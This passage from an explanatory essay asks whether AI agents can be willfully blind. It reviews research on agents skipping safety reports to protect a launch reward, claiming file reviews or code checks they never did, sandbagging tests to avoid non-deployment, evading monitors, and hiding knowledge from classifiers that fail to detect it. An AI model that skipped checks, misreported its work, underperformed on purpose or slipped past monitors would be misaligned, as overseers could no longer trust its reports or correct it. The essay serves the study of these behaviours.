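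Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. This is relevant to the hospital agent, which would presumably turn away from a suspicion because of what it stood to lose rather than on instruction.

The Anthropic researchers who built the lens ran a similar test. The target concept almost never appeared when they gave the model no instruction. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when they told the model to think about it, and in far fewer, but still some, when they told the model to ignore it. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less well than "ignore". People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

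This apparent failure of suppression comes from comparing with a prompt that never mentions the concept. For willful blindness, the better comparison is with a prompt that mentions the concept and gives no instruction about it, because the hospital agent would already have its suspicion from the logs. The researchers found that a bare mention can activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. If that holds generally, an instruction to ignore the concept brings its activation well below the level a mention alone would produce, which is a kind of suppression.

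*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback to language models. In neurofeedback, people watch a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for that sentence fell along a chosen direction. The models learned to predict the label for a new sentence and could also shift their activations toward a label the researchers asked for.

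The shift was much larger when the model wrote its own sentence than when the researchers supplied one. Supplying the sentence is closer to mental avoidance, because the text stays the same and only the internal response changes. With supplied sentences, the shift was close to zero in the early layers and generally grew with depth and model size. The models could control only a small part of their activations. They best controlled directions that had a clear meaning, such as the one separating moral from immoral sentences, or that accounted for much of the variation.

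Lindsey points out that the models in this experiment may have shifted their activations only because they were preparing to write something like the examples. Lindsey's own test has a similar weakness, although the prompt told the models to write nothing but the sentence. In all of these tests, the researchers asked the models to control their activations or offered a reward for doing so, so none of the tests shows a model lowering a suspicion on its own initiative.

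### Whether the model could tell

The conscious-choice reading also requires a model to have some access to what it is doing. Lindsey tested for such access by inserting the pattern for a word into a model's activations and asking whether it detected an "injected thought". At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the word in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could reveal the word. In 100 trials without an insertion, none of the released models reported an injected thought. Models released since then may do better.

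The failures are as relevant as the successes. After Lindsey inserted the pattern for "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept influenced the model's answer, but the model didn't report it. A suspicion could affect the hospital agent in the same way while the agent sincerely, if that word applies, denied having one.

Models can also be wrong about what they intended. In another test, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. A hospital agent's statement that it did or didn't mean to look away would therefore be weak evidence. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*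 (2026), concludes that models' ability to introspect depends heavily on context, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

Models are sometimes better at describing their habits. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in certain ways, and the models could often describe the behavior without being trained to. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with other models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. A model trained to take risky bets described itself correctly in 100% of responses, compared with 82% to 85% for a model trained to write insecure code and 56% to 72% for models trained to get a person to say a secret word.

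An agent trained to skip worrying reports might similarly admit to the habit. But someone can know that he tends to avoid doctors without noticing that he is avoiding one today. Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding a single fixed direction to the activations. That direction is the same whatever the model is reading, so the model may describe its habit correctly without having observed its own behavior.

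### An effort of will

Posner describes mental avoidance as an effort of will that cuts off normal curiosity. People find such effort tiring, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of trying harder. It typically performs about the same amount of calculation for every token, however difficult the decision, and can do more only by writing more text.

"Effort" could instead mean that one process opposes and overcomes another. The tests with "ignore" give this some support, since mentioning a concept appears to raise its activity and the instruction to ignore it appears to lower it. When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed the word "damn". This suggests that the model was tracking its failure, though the word may also just be what an assistant would be expected to say at that point.

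Researchers would also have to show that the hospital agent had some "normal curiosity" to cut off, meaning its suspicion would have led it to open the report if nothing had interfered.

### Three ways to go ahead as if nothing were wrong

Suppose the agent reads the logs, leaves the report closed and releases the assistant. At least three different things could have happened inside it:

- **The suspicion never formed.** The agent processed the low ratings for gravely ill patients but didn't connect them with a fault.
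- **The suspicion formed but had no effect.** The agent represented the danger right up to the release, and the representation didn't influence its choice.
- **The suspicion caused its own suppression.** The agent represented the danger, and this set off processing that weakened the representation or kept it from affecting the choice.

Only self-suppression could count as mental avoidance. If no suspicion formed, the agent had nothing to turn away from. If one formed and stayed active without effect, as the harmfulness score did in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models, the agent didn't turn away from it, and the case is closer to recklessness than to willful blindness.

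Training could be the reason a model never forms a suspicion. The Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related representations largely undid the improvement. If teaching a model to voice a concern can put that concern into its silent processing, training it not to voice worries might keep them from forming there. Nobody inspecting the model would then find a suppressed suspicion, because training would have prevented it from forming.

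The three cases predict different results if researchers measure the agent's suspicion and intervene on it:

| Case | Suspicion while reading the logs | Suspicion at the release | If researchers remove the early suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never formed | Absent | Absent | Nothing changes |
| Formed without effect | Present | Present | The choice stays the same |
| Suppressed itself | Present | Weak, or cut off from the choice | The suppressing process stops too |

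To run the experiment, researchers would first need a measure of suspicion. They could derive a direction from other scenarios, some in which a product is probably faulty and some in which it probably isn't, and confirm that adding it to the model's activations makes the agent ask for evidence or warn a nurse. They would then track the measure token by token as the agent read the logs and made its choice. If the measure rose and then fell, the agent might have suppressed its suspicion, or it might have moved on to the next step.

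The interventions could settle this. If researchers removed the suspicion as soon as it appeared, whatever suppresses it should stop too. If they found and switched off the parts of the model that suppress it, the suspicion should last until the choice, and the agent should open the report more often. The Anthropic researchers already use a related method, holding chosen representations at their normal values for a whole run so that a concept can't re-enter.

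Interventions can also push a model into states it would never reach by itself, so researchers should also vary the logs. Worse logs should normally leave more suspicion at the moment of choice. If suspicion suppresses itself strongly enough, worse logs should eventually leave less. As an invented example, let s be the suspicion the logs first produce, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that suppression begins at 0.5:

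suspicion at the choice = s − 2 × max(0, s − 0.5)

Mildly worrying logs with an s of 0.4 would leave 0.4, while alarming logs with an s of 0.8 would leave only 0.2.

The experiment would need two controls. One is a suspicion of similar strength that has no downside for the agent, such as that the release notes contain spelling mistakes. If that fades just as quickly, the agent isn't turning away from the suspicion of a fault because of what it is about. The other control is for reasonable dismissal. The agent might drop its suspicion of a fault because it noticed that the logs came from an older version of the assistant, which is ordinary thinking and not avoidance. Researchers could give the agent equally good reasons to dismiss both suspicions, and check whether the suspicion of a fault fades more readily.

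No published experiment appears to have found this pattern. Finding it would not satisfy every reading of "deliberate", because the suppression might be as automatic as the sleeping brain's damping of sound. On the goal-directed reading, the suppression would also have to stop once the agent learned that a fault no longer threatened the release. The intention reading would require still more.

If the agent successfully suppressed its suspicion, the suspicion would no longer be active when the agent released the assistant. The agent might then seem to fail the first requirement of willful blindness because it had met the second. Simons's example of the driver with a gun in his briefcase suggests an answer. The driver still seems to know about the gun because the thought would return as soon as someone asked. The agent's suspicion would probably return too, as long as the logs were still in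 its context. If the software had already cleared them, the agent would be more like the driver who loaded the gun a year ago and forgot.

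## Selective tool use and declining to verify

Software logs record whether a model opened a report, so declining to look is the easiest form of avoidance to study. Economists have studied the same choice in people for almost twenty years, mostly with a simple game involving money.

### How often people decline free information

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. Their choice also determined how much a stranger got. In one version of the game, the stranger got $1 under A and $5 under B, so taking the extra dollar cost the stranger $4. In the other version, the stranger's payments were reversed, so A was better for both of them. Participants didn't know which version they were playing but could find out by clicking a button.

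*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of this research, reports that 44% of participants made their choice without clicking, even though the click was free. Most people seem to care about the stranger when they can't avoid the facts. Among participants who knew from the start that A would hurt the stranger, 74% chose B, compared with only 37% of those in the same position who had to click to find out.

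Some participants may have skipped the click just to save effort or get paid sooner. In a replication, Larson and Capra (2009) removed this explanation by having participants open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payment. Both choices took the same effort, and 53% still chose not to know. All of them then took the extra dollar. The experiment had only 54 students in all, but later work supports it. Grossman and Hua compiled 14 studies of the game, in which 45% of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant, with rates from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a wider set of variations with 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided easily available information, and that altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points lower than when participants received the information.

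The best evidence that people avoid information on purpose is that they do it less when they have less reason to. Grossman and Hua report that people look more often when the information is less likely to make them feel obliged to act. Ignorance is also more common when it is the default, but people readily choose to look when ignorance would no longer give them an excuse. Some people skip the information without trying to avoid it, and inattention, limited memory or shortsighted reasoning may explain a sizable share of the skipping.

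Few of these participants would count as willfully blind in court. In Larson and Capra's version, a coin flip decided which game they were playing, so they knew that the chance of hurting the stranger was 50%, which is hardly a high probability. The experiments suggest that a model avoiding a finding would skip the report more often when the finding would oblige it to do something unwelcome, even though reading it takes the same effort.

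### Four models and an optional safety report

SAFE, the benchmark in which Tafveez had models play a clinical director, contains 900 scenarios. Each combines one of five fields, such as healthcare or cybersecurity, with one of three probabilities that the evidence will reveal an issue, four levels of severity, five costs of looking and three ways of presenting the evidence. Four models faced every scenario five times, for a total of 18,000 decisions. The table shows how often the models looked when the prompt offered a report by name.

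| Model | All scenarios | From negligible to high severity | From a 10% to a 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

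Severity had the largest effect. In the negligible scenarios, the prompt described past issues as documentation errors that affected no users, while in the high-severity scenarios it described error rates 34% above baseline for a protected demographic group. The high-severity harm also differs in kind and brings legal exposure, so its size may not explain the whole effect.

Looking carried a penalty of 0, 10, 30 or 60 points. Larger penalties made three of the four models look less, while Opus 4.8 hardly changed. The way the evidence was presented made little difference overall, though all four models looked slightly more often when they had to search the project records for a report that might not exist than when the prompt offered them a report.

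Models that looked usually acted on what they found. When the finding called for a halt, o3 halted in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 93.8% and both Claude models in 100%. Similarly, most participants in the money game were fair when they knew the facts.

### What a look is worth

A skipped report is better evidence of avoidance if looking would have been worth the cost. Take SAFE's payoffs of 100 points for a successful launch, −150 for a failed one and 0 for a cancelled one, and let p be the chance that the report reveals an issue and c the cost of opening it. Suppose that an undetected issue always makes the launch fail, and that a model that finds an issue cancels. The expected scores are then:

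Skip: 100(1 − p) − 150p

Look: 100(1 − p) − c

The value of the information is 150p, and the model gains 150p − c by looking, so it does better by looking whenever 150p is greater than c.

| Chance of an issue | Free | Costs 10 | Costs 30 | Costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 5 | −15 | −45 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 | 75 | 45 |

When there is a 10% chance of an issue and reading the report deducts 30 points, a model scores 15 points more on average by skipping it. The points alone can explain that choice, without any aversion to the contents. When the chance is 70% and the deduction is 60 points, skipping loses 45 points on average, so the deduction can't justify it. On these assumptions, a model that only maximized expected points would read the report in nine of the twelve combinations of chance and deduction, skip it in two and be indifferent in one.

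Overall, o3 looked less than that. But the value of looking depends heavily on the chance f that an undetected issue makes a launch fail, which SAFE's prompts never specify. A model that has read of an issue and launches anyway can expect 100(1 − f) − 150f points, or 100 − 250f. If f is below 40%, this is more than the zero points for cancelling, so the model would launch whatever the report contained, and reading it is worth nothing. If f is higher, looking gains p(250f − 100) − c.

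A documentation error that affects no users has an f close to zero, so o3 had good reason to skip 85% of those reports. Even with a 70% chance of an issue, an f of 60% would make the information worth only 35 points. Skipping a report that cost 60 points would then be better than opening it by 25 points, rather than worse by 45. So without knowing what a model assumed about f, we can't be sure that any given paid report was worth opening. Tafveez also allowed a third response to a finding, partial mitigation, which the calculation leaves out because the prompts don't give it a definite score.

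The points also leave out most of what matters about a triage system, since a failed launch loses 150 points no matter how many patients it harms. Opus 4.8 almost always checked, even when checking probably lost points. It may have given patients more weight than the scoring system gives them, or it may just be in the habit of checking.

SAFE doesn't let the director cancel without looking, an option a careful director would consider. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes a similar choice for an agent that can act on a stored belief, verify it first or abstain. If the check is imperfect, verifying is worthwhile only when the stakes are in a middle range. At lower stakes the agent should act, and at higher stakes it should abstain, whatever the check shows. In SAFE, if there were a 70% chance of a launch-breaking issue, looking would earn 30 − c points on average, where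 c is the number of points deducted for looking, and cancelling would earn zero. Looking would therefore be the best option only if c were below 30. A director who cancelled without looking would be just as ignorant as one who launched without looking, but would not have put any patients at risk.

### Whether more suspicion meant less looking

A willfully blind model should look less often as an issue becomes more likely. The three models with room to change instead looked more often when the stated chance rose from 10% to 70%, by 13 percentage points for o3, 14 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Sonnet 4.6. The only decrease was in o3, which looked slightly less often at 70% than at 40%, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

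This is fairly weak evidence against avoidance. In most of these scenarios, the model could read about an issue in the report and still launch, so bad news could not leave it worse off, apart from the resources it used to look. A model has no reason to avoid bad news that can't leave it worse off, so its behavior here reveals little about what it would do if the news could.

A higher chance of an issue also makes the report more valuable, which could hide some avoidance. If undetected issues always made the launch fail, a model that maximized points would read the report at two of the four prices when the chance was 10% and at all four when it was 70%. That rise of 50 percentage points is far larger than any of the models showed. Perhaps something discouraged them from reading it, or perhaps they gave the chance of an issue little weight.

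Tafveez's further tests favor inattention as the explanation. These tests took runs in which a model had skipped the evidence, changed one feature of the prompt and asked again. When the stated chance was raised to 70%, o3 looked in only 9% of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 19% and Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. Opus 4.8, which had rarely skipped the evidence in the first place, looked in 66%. Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher probability in at least 92% of its explanations, so it noticed the number but usually didn't act on it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) proposes giving agents an estimated probability so that they can weigh the value of exploring against the resources it uses. The model must still work out how to use the estimate, and SAFE suggests that models may not do this well.

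Removing the burden of looking had a much larger effect, turning 91% to 100% of the skips into looks. Raising the severity did the same for 79% to 100%. These figures show that the burden was enough to explain many of the skips, as with FedEx's unopened packages. They don't show how often it explains skipping across the whole benchmark, because Tafveez selected cases in which each change could plausibly matter.

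### When a finding would threaten the launch

Tafveez ran a separate experiment in which a finding could have unwelcome consequences. In its 50 scenarios, the evidence was a set of background records. Reviewing them required no points in half of the conditions and 60 points in the other half. The prompt also varied what would follow if the model found a problem. It either imposed no duty, required the model to address the problem before launch, or imposed the same duty and warned, "This may delay or cancel the project."

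When the records were free and there was no duty, all four models reviewed them every time. Adding the duty and the warning cut o3's review rate to 40% and Sonnet 4.6's to 90%, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stayed at 100%. When Tafveez removed the warning but kept the duty, o3's rate rose to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 96%.

Tafveez concludes that the models were mainly protecting the reward for launching. The duty to fix a problem had little effect by itself, so Tafveez thinks the results weaken the case for strategic ignorance, in which a model avoids evidence because of the burden of knowing. This is a reasonable account of what o3 stood to lose, but it doesn't rule out that o3 was avoiding knowledge, because people often avoid knowledge to protect a reward. Pentalpha, for example, had fryers to sell, and Musselman's practice collected thousands of dollars for each device.

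Ignorance could protect the reward if any finding cancels the project. Looking at free records then earns 100(1 − p) points on average, while skipping them earns 100 − 250pf. Skipping is better by p(100 − 250f), which is positive as long as f is below 40%. If there is a 70% chance of an issue (p) and a 10% chance that such an issue makes the launch fail (f), the model gains 52.5 points by not looking. It also gains more as an issue becomes more likely, so the incentive now favors the willfully blind pattern. If the records were certain to reveal nothing, the model would lose nothing by opening them. The model is therefore like the agent in the earlier table that would have to cancel if it read of a fault, and on Ward and colleagues' definition that agent intends its ignorance.

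A court that followed *Heredia* would not care that o3's motive was points. In circuits that require a wish for a legal defense, o3 would not count as willfully blind. It would also fail Simons's further test, because a model that knew of the problem would have had to fix it before launching. o3 could not use FedEx's excuse, because the records were free.

The wording of the prompts partly supports this interpretation and partly weakens it. One supporting detail is that the duty applied only if the model reviewed the records and found "actionable concerns". If the review itself had triggered the duty, o3 might have skipped the review to avoid the procedure, whatever the records contained. In one of SAFE's main conditions, which is close to that case, Tafveez told the models that requesting the report would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet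 4.6 requested the report almost every time, and o3 requested it more often than when looking meant losing points. So o3 doesn't seem to avoid looking whenever cancellation is mentioned, although the two experiments used different scenarios and can't be compared directly.

The baseline counts against the interpretation. In the condition without a duty, the prompt also told the models that a review would not itself trigger a delay or cancellation, and added, "You may use the information however you think best". Part of o3's fall from 100% to 40% may therefore have occurred because the condition with a duty lacked this reassurance.

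The condition with a duty but no warning is also odd. Fixing a serious problem before launch would presumably take time, and every prompt stated that a delayed launch earned nothing. A model that thought this through would have seen the threat to its reward even without the warning. The large gap between 86% and 40% suggests that o3 responded mostly to consequences stated in the prompt, whereas a person who avoids bad news usually doesn't need to be told the consequences.

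When Tafveez removed the duty from cases in which a model had skipped the records, o3 reversed its choice in 64% of them, Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, and GPT-5.5 in none of 23. This is close to a devaluation test, because removing the duty changed the consequences of a finding. For o3 at least, much of the skipping seems to depend on those consequences, as the goal-directed reading requires.

Two of the models showed the opposite pattern when looking at the records meant losing 60 points. This penalty cut GPT-5.5's rate of looking to 33% and Opus 4.8's to 72%, but adding the duty and the warning raised the rates to 55% and 96%. A model avoiding the burden of knowledge should have looked less after these additions. Tafveez suggests that mentioning a duty may have made the review seem like part of the procedure rather than optional.

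None of the models said it skipped in order to stay ignorant. In the main experiment, another language model sorted the explanations for skipping and found none that treated not knowing as useful. It checked for this reason first, so it could not have missed one by filing the explanation under cost. However, the standard for counting an explanation as this kind was strict, and the prompt asked for the decision before the explanation, so the models may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

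The experiment also leaves open whether o3 meets the suspicion requirement. Tafveez kept each scenario's probability of an issue the same across the conditions, so the comparisons don't show whether o3 skipped the check more often when it had more reason to worry. If o3, given the duty and the warning, checked less often at a 70% chance of an issue than at 10%, it would look much more like a willfully blind person. If it checked equally often at both, it might be avoiding anything that could cancel a project, however likely an issue was.

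### Ignorance with a good reason

Staying ignorant on purpose isn't always wrong. An employer may hide the names on job applications to judge them fairly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can do something similar. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared the answers with those the models gave when the prompt mentioned neither.

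Telling the models to ignore race and gender made their answers less like the ones they gave without that information. For GPT-4.1, the average gap between the two, measured in the log-odds of a "yes", rose from 3.85 to 4.64. It rose to 9.24 when the researchers asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without knowing. The instructions did reduce some differences between groups, but they didn't reproduce the answers given without the information. This is another reason to doubt that a model can easily set aside something it has already read.

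Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy saw only what the model chose to send, so the model could leave out the person's race and gender. Without any instruction about bias, Qwen never used the tool and GPT-4.1 used it 3% of the time. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1's messages never explicitly mentioned race or gender, though some revealed gender through pronouns.

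This is a clear outward step toward ignorance, and the model seems to take it because the copy won't know. Yet it would be odd to call the model willfully blind, since it still has the facts in its own context and only the copy lacks them. More importantly, race and gender shouldn't affect a loan decision, while a clinical validation report should affect the decision to release a triage system. On Sarch's view, a person releasing such a system has a duty to find out whether it is safe, but nobody has a duty to find out a loan applicant's race. Avoidance can therefore be deliberate without being blameworthy.

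The hospital agent could also misuse this tool by leaving the test logs out of its question to the blinded copy, as Pentalpha did when it didn't tell its lawyer about its copying. In the experiment, the models sometimes overruled their blinded copies and gave answers that favored the user. Christian and Mazor regard this as knowing bias, since the model had seen the impartial answer.

People occasionally choose ignorance for good reasons in the money game too. According to Grossman and Hua, some avoid learning the payoffs to commit themselves to cooperating, but this is rare and often disappears when the game changes slightly.

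### Checks that agents skip in ordinary work

The models in SAFE were told that they could look and what it would cost, but an agent at work usually has to notice for itself that something needs checking. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on five file reviews, running most of the models in their developers' command-line software. One task resembled the hospital agent's because the agent had to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. All the files would have fit in each model's context.

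In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one of the files it was supposed to review unopened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line of it. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it opened every file in only 47% of its runs. The researchers had planted defects in the material, and agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

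The user had asked for a complete review, so these agents had a clearer duty to look than most defendants do, which would satisfy part of Sarch's test. But the experiment measured which files the agents opened, not whether they suspected anything about the files they left closed. The amount of work seems a more likely explanation for the unread files than fear of their contents, since agents read the smallest share of the text in the two tasks with the most text. When the researchers required agents to divide the work among subagents (further copies that each take part of the task), Claude models and most of the GPT models tested left fewer files unread.

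In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap. Its context contained a record of which files it had opened, so this behavior is closer to concealment than to avoidance. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, though they didn't test this. If so, the agent would have a strong incentive not to look, because reading the last few files would take effort without increasing the reward.

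Agents also skip checks on their own work. *AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build other agents and compared the builders' final reports with records of what they did. In four of six unsupported reports from one set of tasks, the agent claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version of the code, or of the part it vouched for, had never run. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking a trip wrote that it could see the reservation details, although it hadn't taken the snapshot that would have shown it the page. It then created two calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status. The agents seem more like people who assume that a job went well, and nothing in these cases suggests that they thought the code was broken or the booking had failed.

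Other agents check and still miss the problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents wrote and ran their own tests and declared a request finished once these passed, even when the tests had missed a mistake. On average, they completed 51% of the series. When asked to judge whether a finished piece of code was correct, models were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

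The coding agents' reliance on their own weak tests partly resembles Musselman's reliance on the manufacturer's consultant. But she had better sources to ask, while the agents had no access to the hidden tests that would have exposed their mistakes. The agents also used reports of failure when they got them. After Cuadron and Gupta told agents when a request had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of completed series rose to 59%.

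Skipping may also be less common in small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and coding software on a small set of files, with a shortcut available that made the job look finished when it wasn't. In 12 runs, most of them never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. The two worst, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, did so twice. Taking a shortcut is different from leaving a file unread, but the result is consistent with agents skipping more when they have more to do.

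The realistic studies therefore show a great deal of skipping but no evidence of suspicion, while Tafveez's experiment gives a model a reason to avoid a finding but involves no real files. A better test of willful blindness would combine real files with a reason to avoid what they contain. Researchers could give the hospital agent a folder with two unopened reports of the same length, one on patient safety and one on server costs. They would vary whether the test logs were alarming and whether a safety problem would stop the release. An agent that was avoiding the finding should skip the safety report most often when the logs were alarming and a problem would stop the release, but still open the report on server costs. If it skipped both reports equally often whatever the logs contained, it would more likely be reading too little in general.

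## Sandbagging and failing to report

Suppose the hospital agent does open the validation report. It reads that the triage assistant misses heart attacks, releases the assistant anyway and tells the administrator that the deployment went smoothly. This is concealment, which means keeping from others what one already knows. If a model can know anything, this agent knows about the fault, so it meets the law's knowledge requirement directly, without willful blindness as a substitute. It also couldn't meet the deliberate-avoidance requirement, because it has already learned of the fault.

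By not reporting something, an agent can conceal one fact and avoid learning another. An agent that has read the alarming test logs but not the report knows what the logs contain but only suspects the fault. If it leaves the logs out of its message to the administrator, it conceals them. It also avoids learning of the fault, but only if mentioning the logs would probably have brought it an answer, for example because the administrator would have ordered a check and told the agent the result.

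Much of what researchers record as deception by AI agents is concealment in this sense. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in deception, which METR scores by the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. An agent that hides its own action usually has a record of it in its context, so it has nothing left to learn about what it did.

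Developers' honesty tests also mostly concern what a model tells people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's safety and abilities, separately measures whether the model leaves out facts the user would clearly find important, whether it fails to disclose its own bad or lazy work, and whether it claims that a task is complete or verified when it isn't. A model that avoided finding bad news could do well on the first measure because it would have no bad news to leave out.

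### Sandbagging and what resembles it

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, usually on a test. It worries researchers because developers and governments rely on tests to judge how dangerous a model is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early experiment by van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions it readily answered under other instructions.

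The model's results under the two sets of instructions show that it had the answers. Sandbagging on a test of knowledge is therefore concealment, and is further from willful blindness than leaving a report unopened. The experiment shows that a model can underperform when told to, but doesn't show that it would do so for reasons of its own.

A second experiment in *Lessons from a Chimp* comes closer to that. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored lower than it had without the warning, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. Nobody had told it to do badly, though the prompt supplied both the goal and the threat to that goal.

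A model can also score badly because its developer trained it to refuse. If it declines every question about dangerous pathogens, it may get no points on a biology test that it could have passed. A plain refusal hides much less than a wrong answer, because the tester can see that the model declined.

The remaining explanation for a low score is that the model doesn't know the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) checks this with a method forensic neuropsychologists use to tell real impairment from faked impairment. A patient who doesn't know the answers on a multiple-choice test will score near chance, so one who scores significantly below chance must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them.

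For example, someone guessing on 100 questions with four options each would get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right is about 1 in 7,000, so a score of 10 is strong evidence of knowledge, provided that someone without the knowledge would guess separately on each question.

A language model that doesn't know the answers may not guess at random. In the *Below-Chance Blindness* experiment, small models told to underperform favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that knew nothing and always chose D would get only 10 right if D was correct in only 10 of them. Shuffling the options would bring its score back to about 25, whereas a model avoiding the right answers would stay near 10. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026),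 warns that a sufficiently sophisticated model could in principle fake its pattern of answers as well as its score. A score near chance therefore doesn't show that a model is ignorant.

### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic looked for sandbagging by Opus 5 in 850 transcripts of tests for dangerous capabilities. Of these, 500 were on chemical and biological weapons and came from a version of the model without safeguards, which largely rules out trained refusal as an explanation for low scores there. An automated grader flagged 18 of the 850 as at least slightly suspicious.

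In 16 of these, the model had found a way to score more points but decided not to use it because it thought this would game the test or miss the point of the task. It deliberately scored lower than it could have, but it was hardly hiding an ability that the test was meant to measure.

Another flagged transcript is closer to a failure to report. The model considered whether to point out some limitations and possible fixes, decided that they were outside the task, and resolved to "mention nothing about it". Its silence could be concealment, but it could not be a way to avoid learning of the limitations, since the model had already identified them. The model may also have been right that they were outside the task.

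Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the test results. But the audit relied on transcripts, so it could have missed a model that left its reasons out of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that the findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that the model can do this but not that it is inclined to.

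According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI also wrote that it "would likely be unable to catch" Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. In the same article, the evaluator Apollo cautions that low rates of misbehavior in its tests are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognized it was being tested. Recent system cards therefore can't establish that models don't sandbag, even when they report finding no sandbagging.

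### Proving that a silent model knew

If a model conceals something successfully, an investigator has to show that it knew. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tested whether this can be shown from a model's writing alone. They made models hide what they knew about a subject such as athletes, wars or philosophy, some by instructing them in the prompt and others by fine-tuning them.

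The researchers then asked these models and honest versions of them for short stories unrelated to the hidden subject. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell the two sets of stories apart. Half of the stories in each test came from honest models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Concealment by fine-tuning was easy to spot. The classifier was consistently right more than 95% of the time, even when both the model and the hidden subject were new to it. Fine-tuning had made the writing less fluent and more repetitive, which probably made the concealment easier to detect.

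Concealment by prompt was much harder to spot. For models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was right at most 73% of the time, even after training on stories from the same model it was testing. Ten computer science students were right 64% of the time, but their individual judgments agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

For models above 70 billion parameters, including GPT-5, the classifier did no better than chance, though it had again trained on each model's own stories. It gave every story the same label, and a larger classifier didn't help. Ashok and colleagues also tried an existing lie detector that asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, but it wrongly flagged an honest Llama 3 model as concealing something.

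These results mean that if such a classifier found no sign of concealment in a large model, that would not be evidence that the model had nothing to hide. But they don't rule out learning what a model knows by other means, since the classifier used stories on unrelated subjects. An investigator who suspects a particular fault could ask about it directly and vary what the model stands to gain or lose by answering.

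For the hospital agent, the software log would often be better evidence than any classifier. If the log shows that the agent opened the validation report, the text describing the fault entered its context, although the agent may still have failed to understand it. The log wouldn't help with something the model learned in pretraining. For example, the model might have learned that some fingertip oxygen sensors give misleadingly high readings for patients with dark skin, and then released an assistant that relies on them without mentioning the problem. No record would show when it learned that fact or whether it had the fact in mind at the release.

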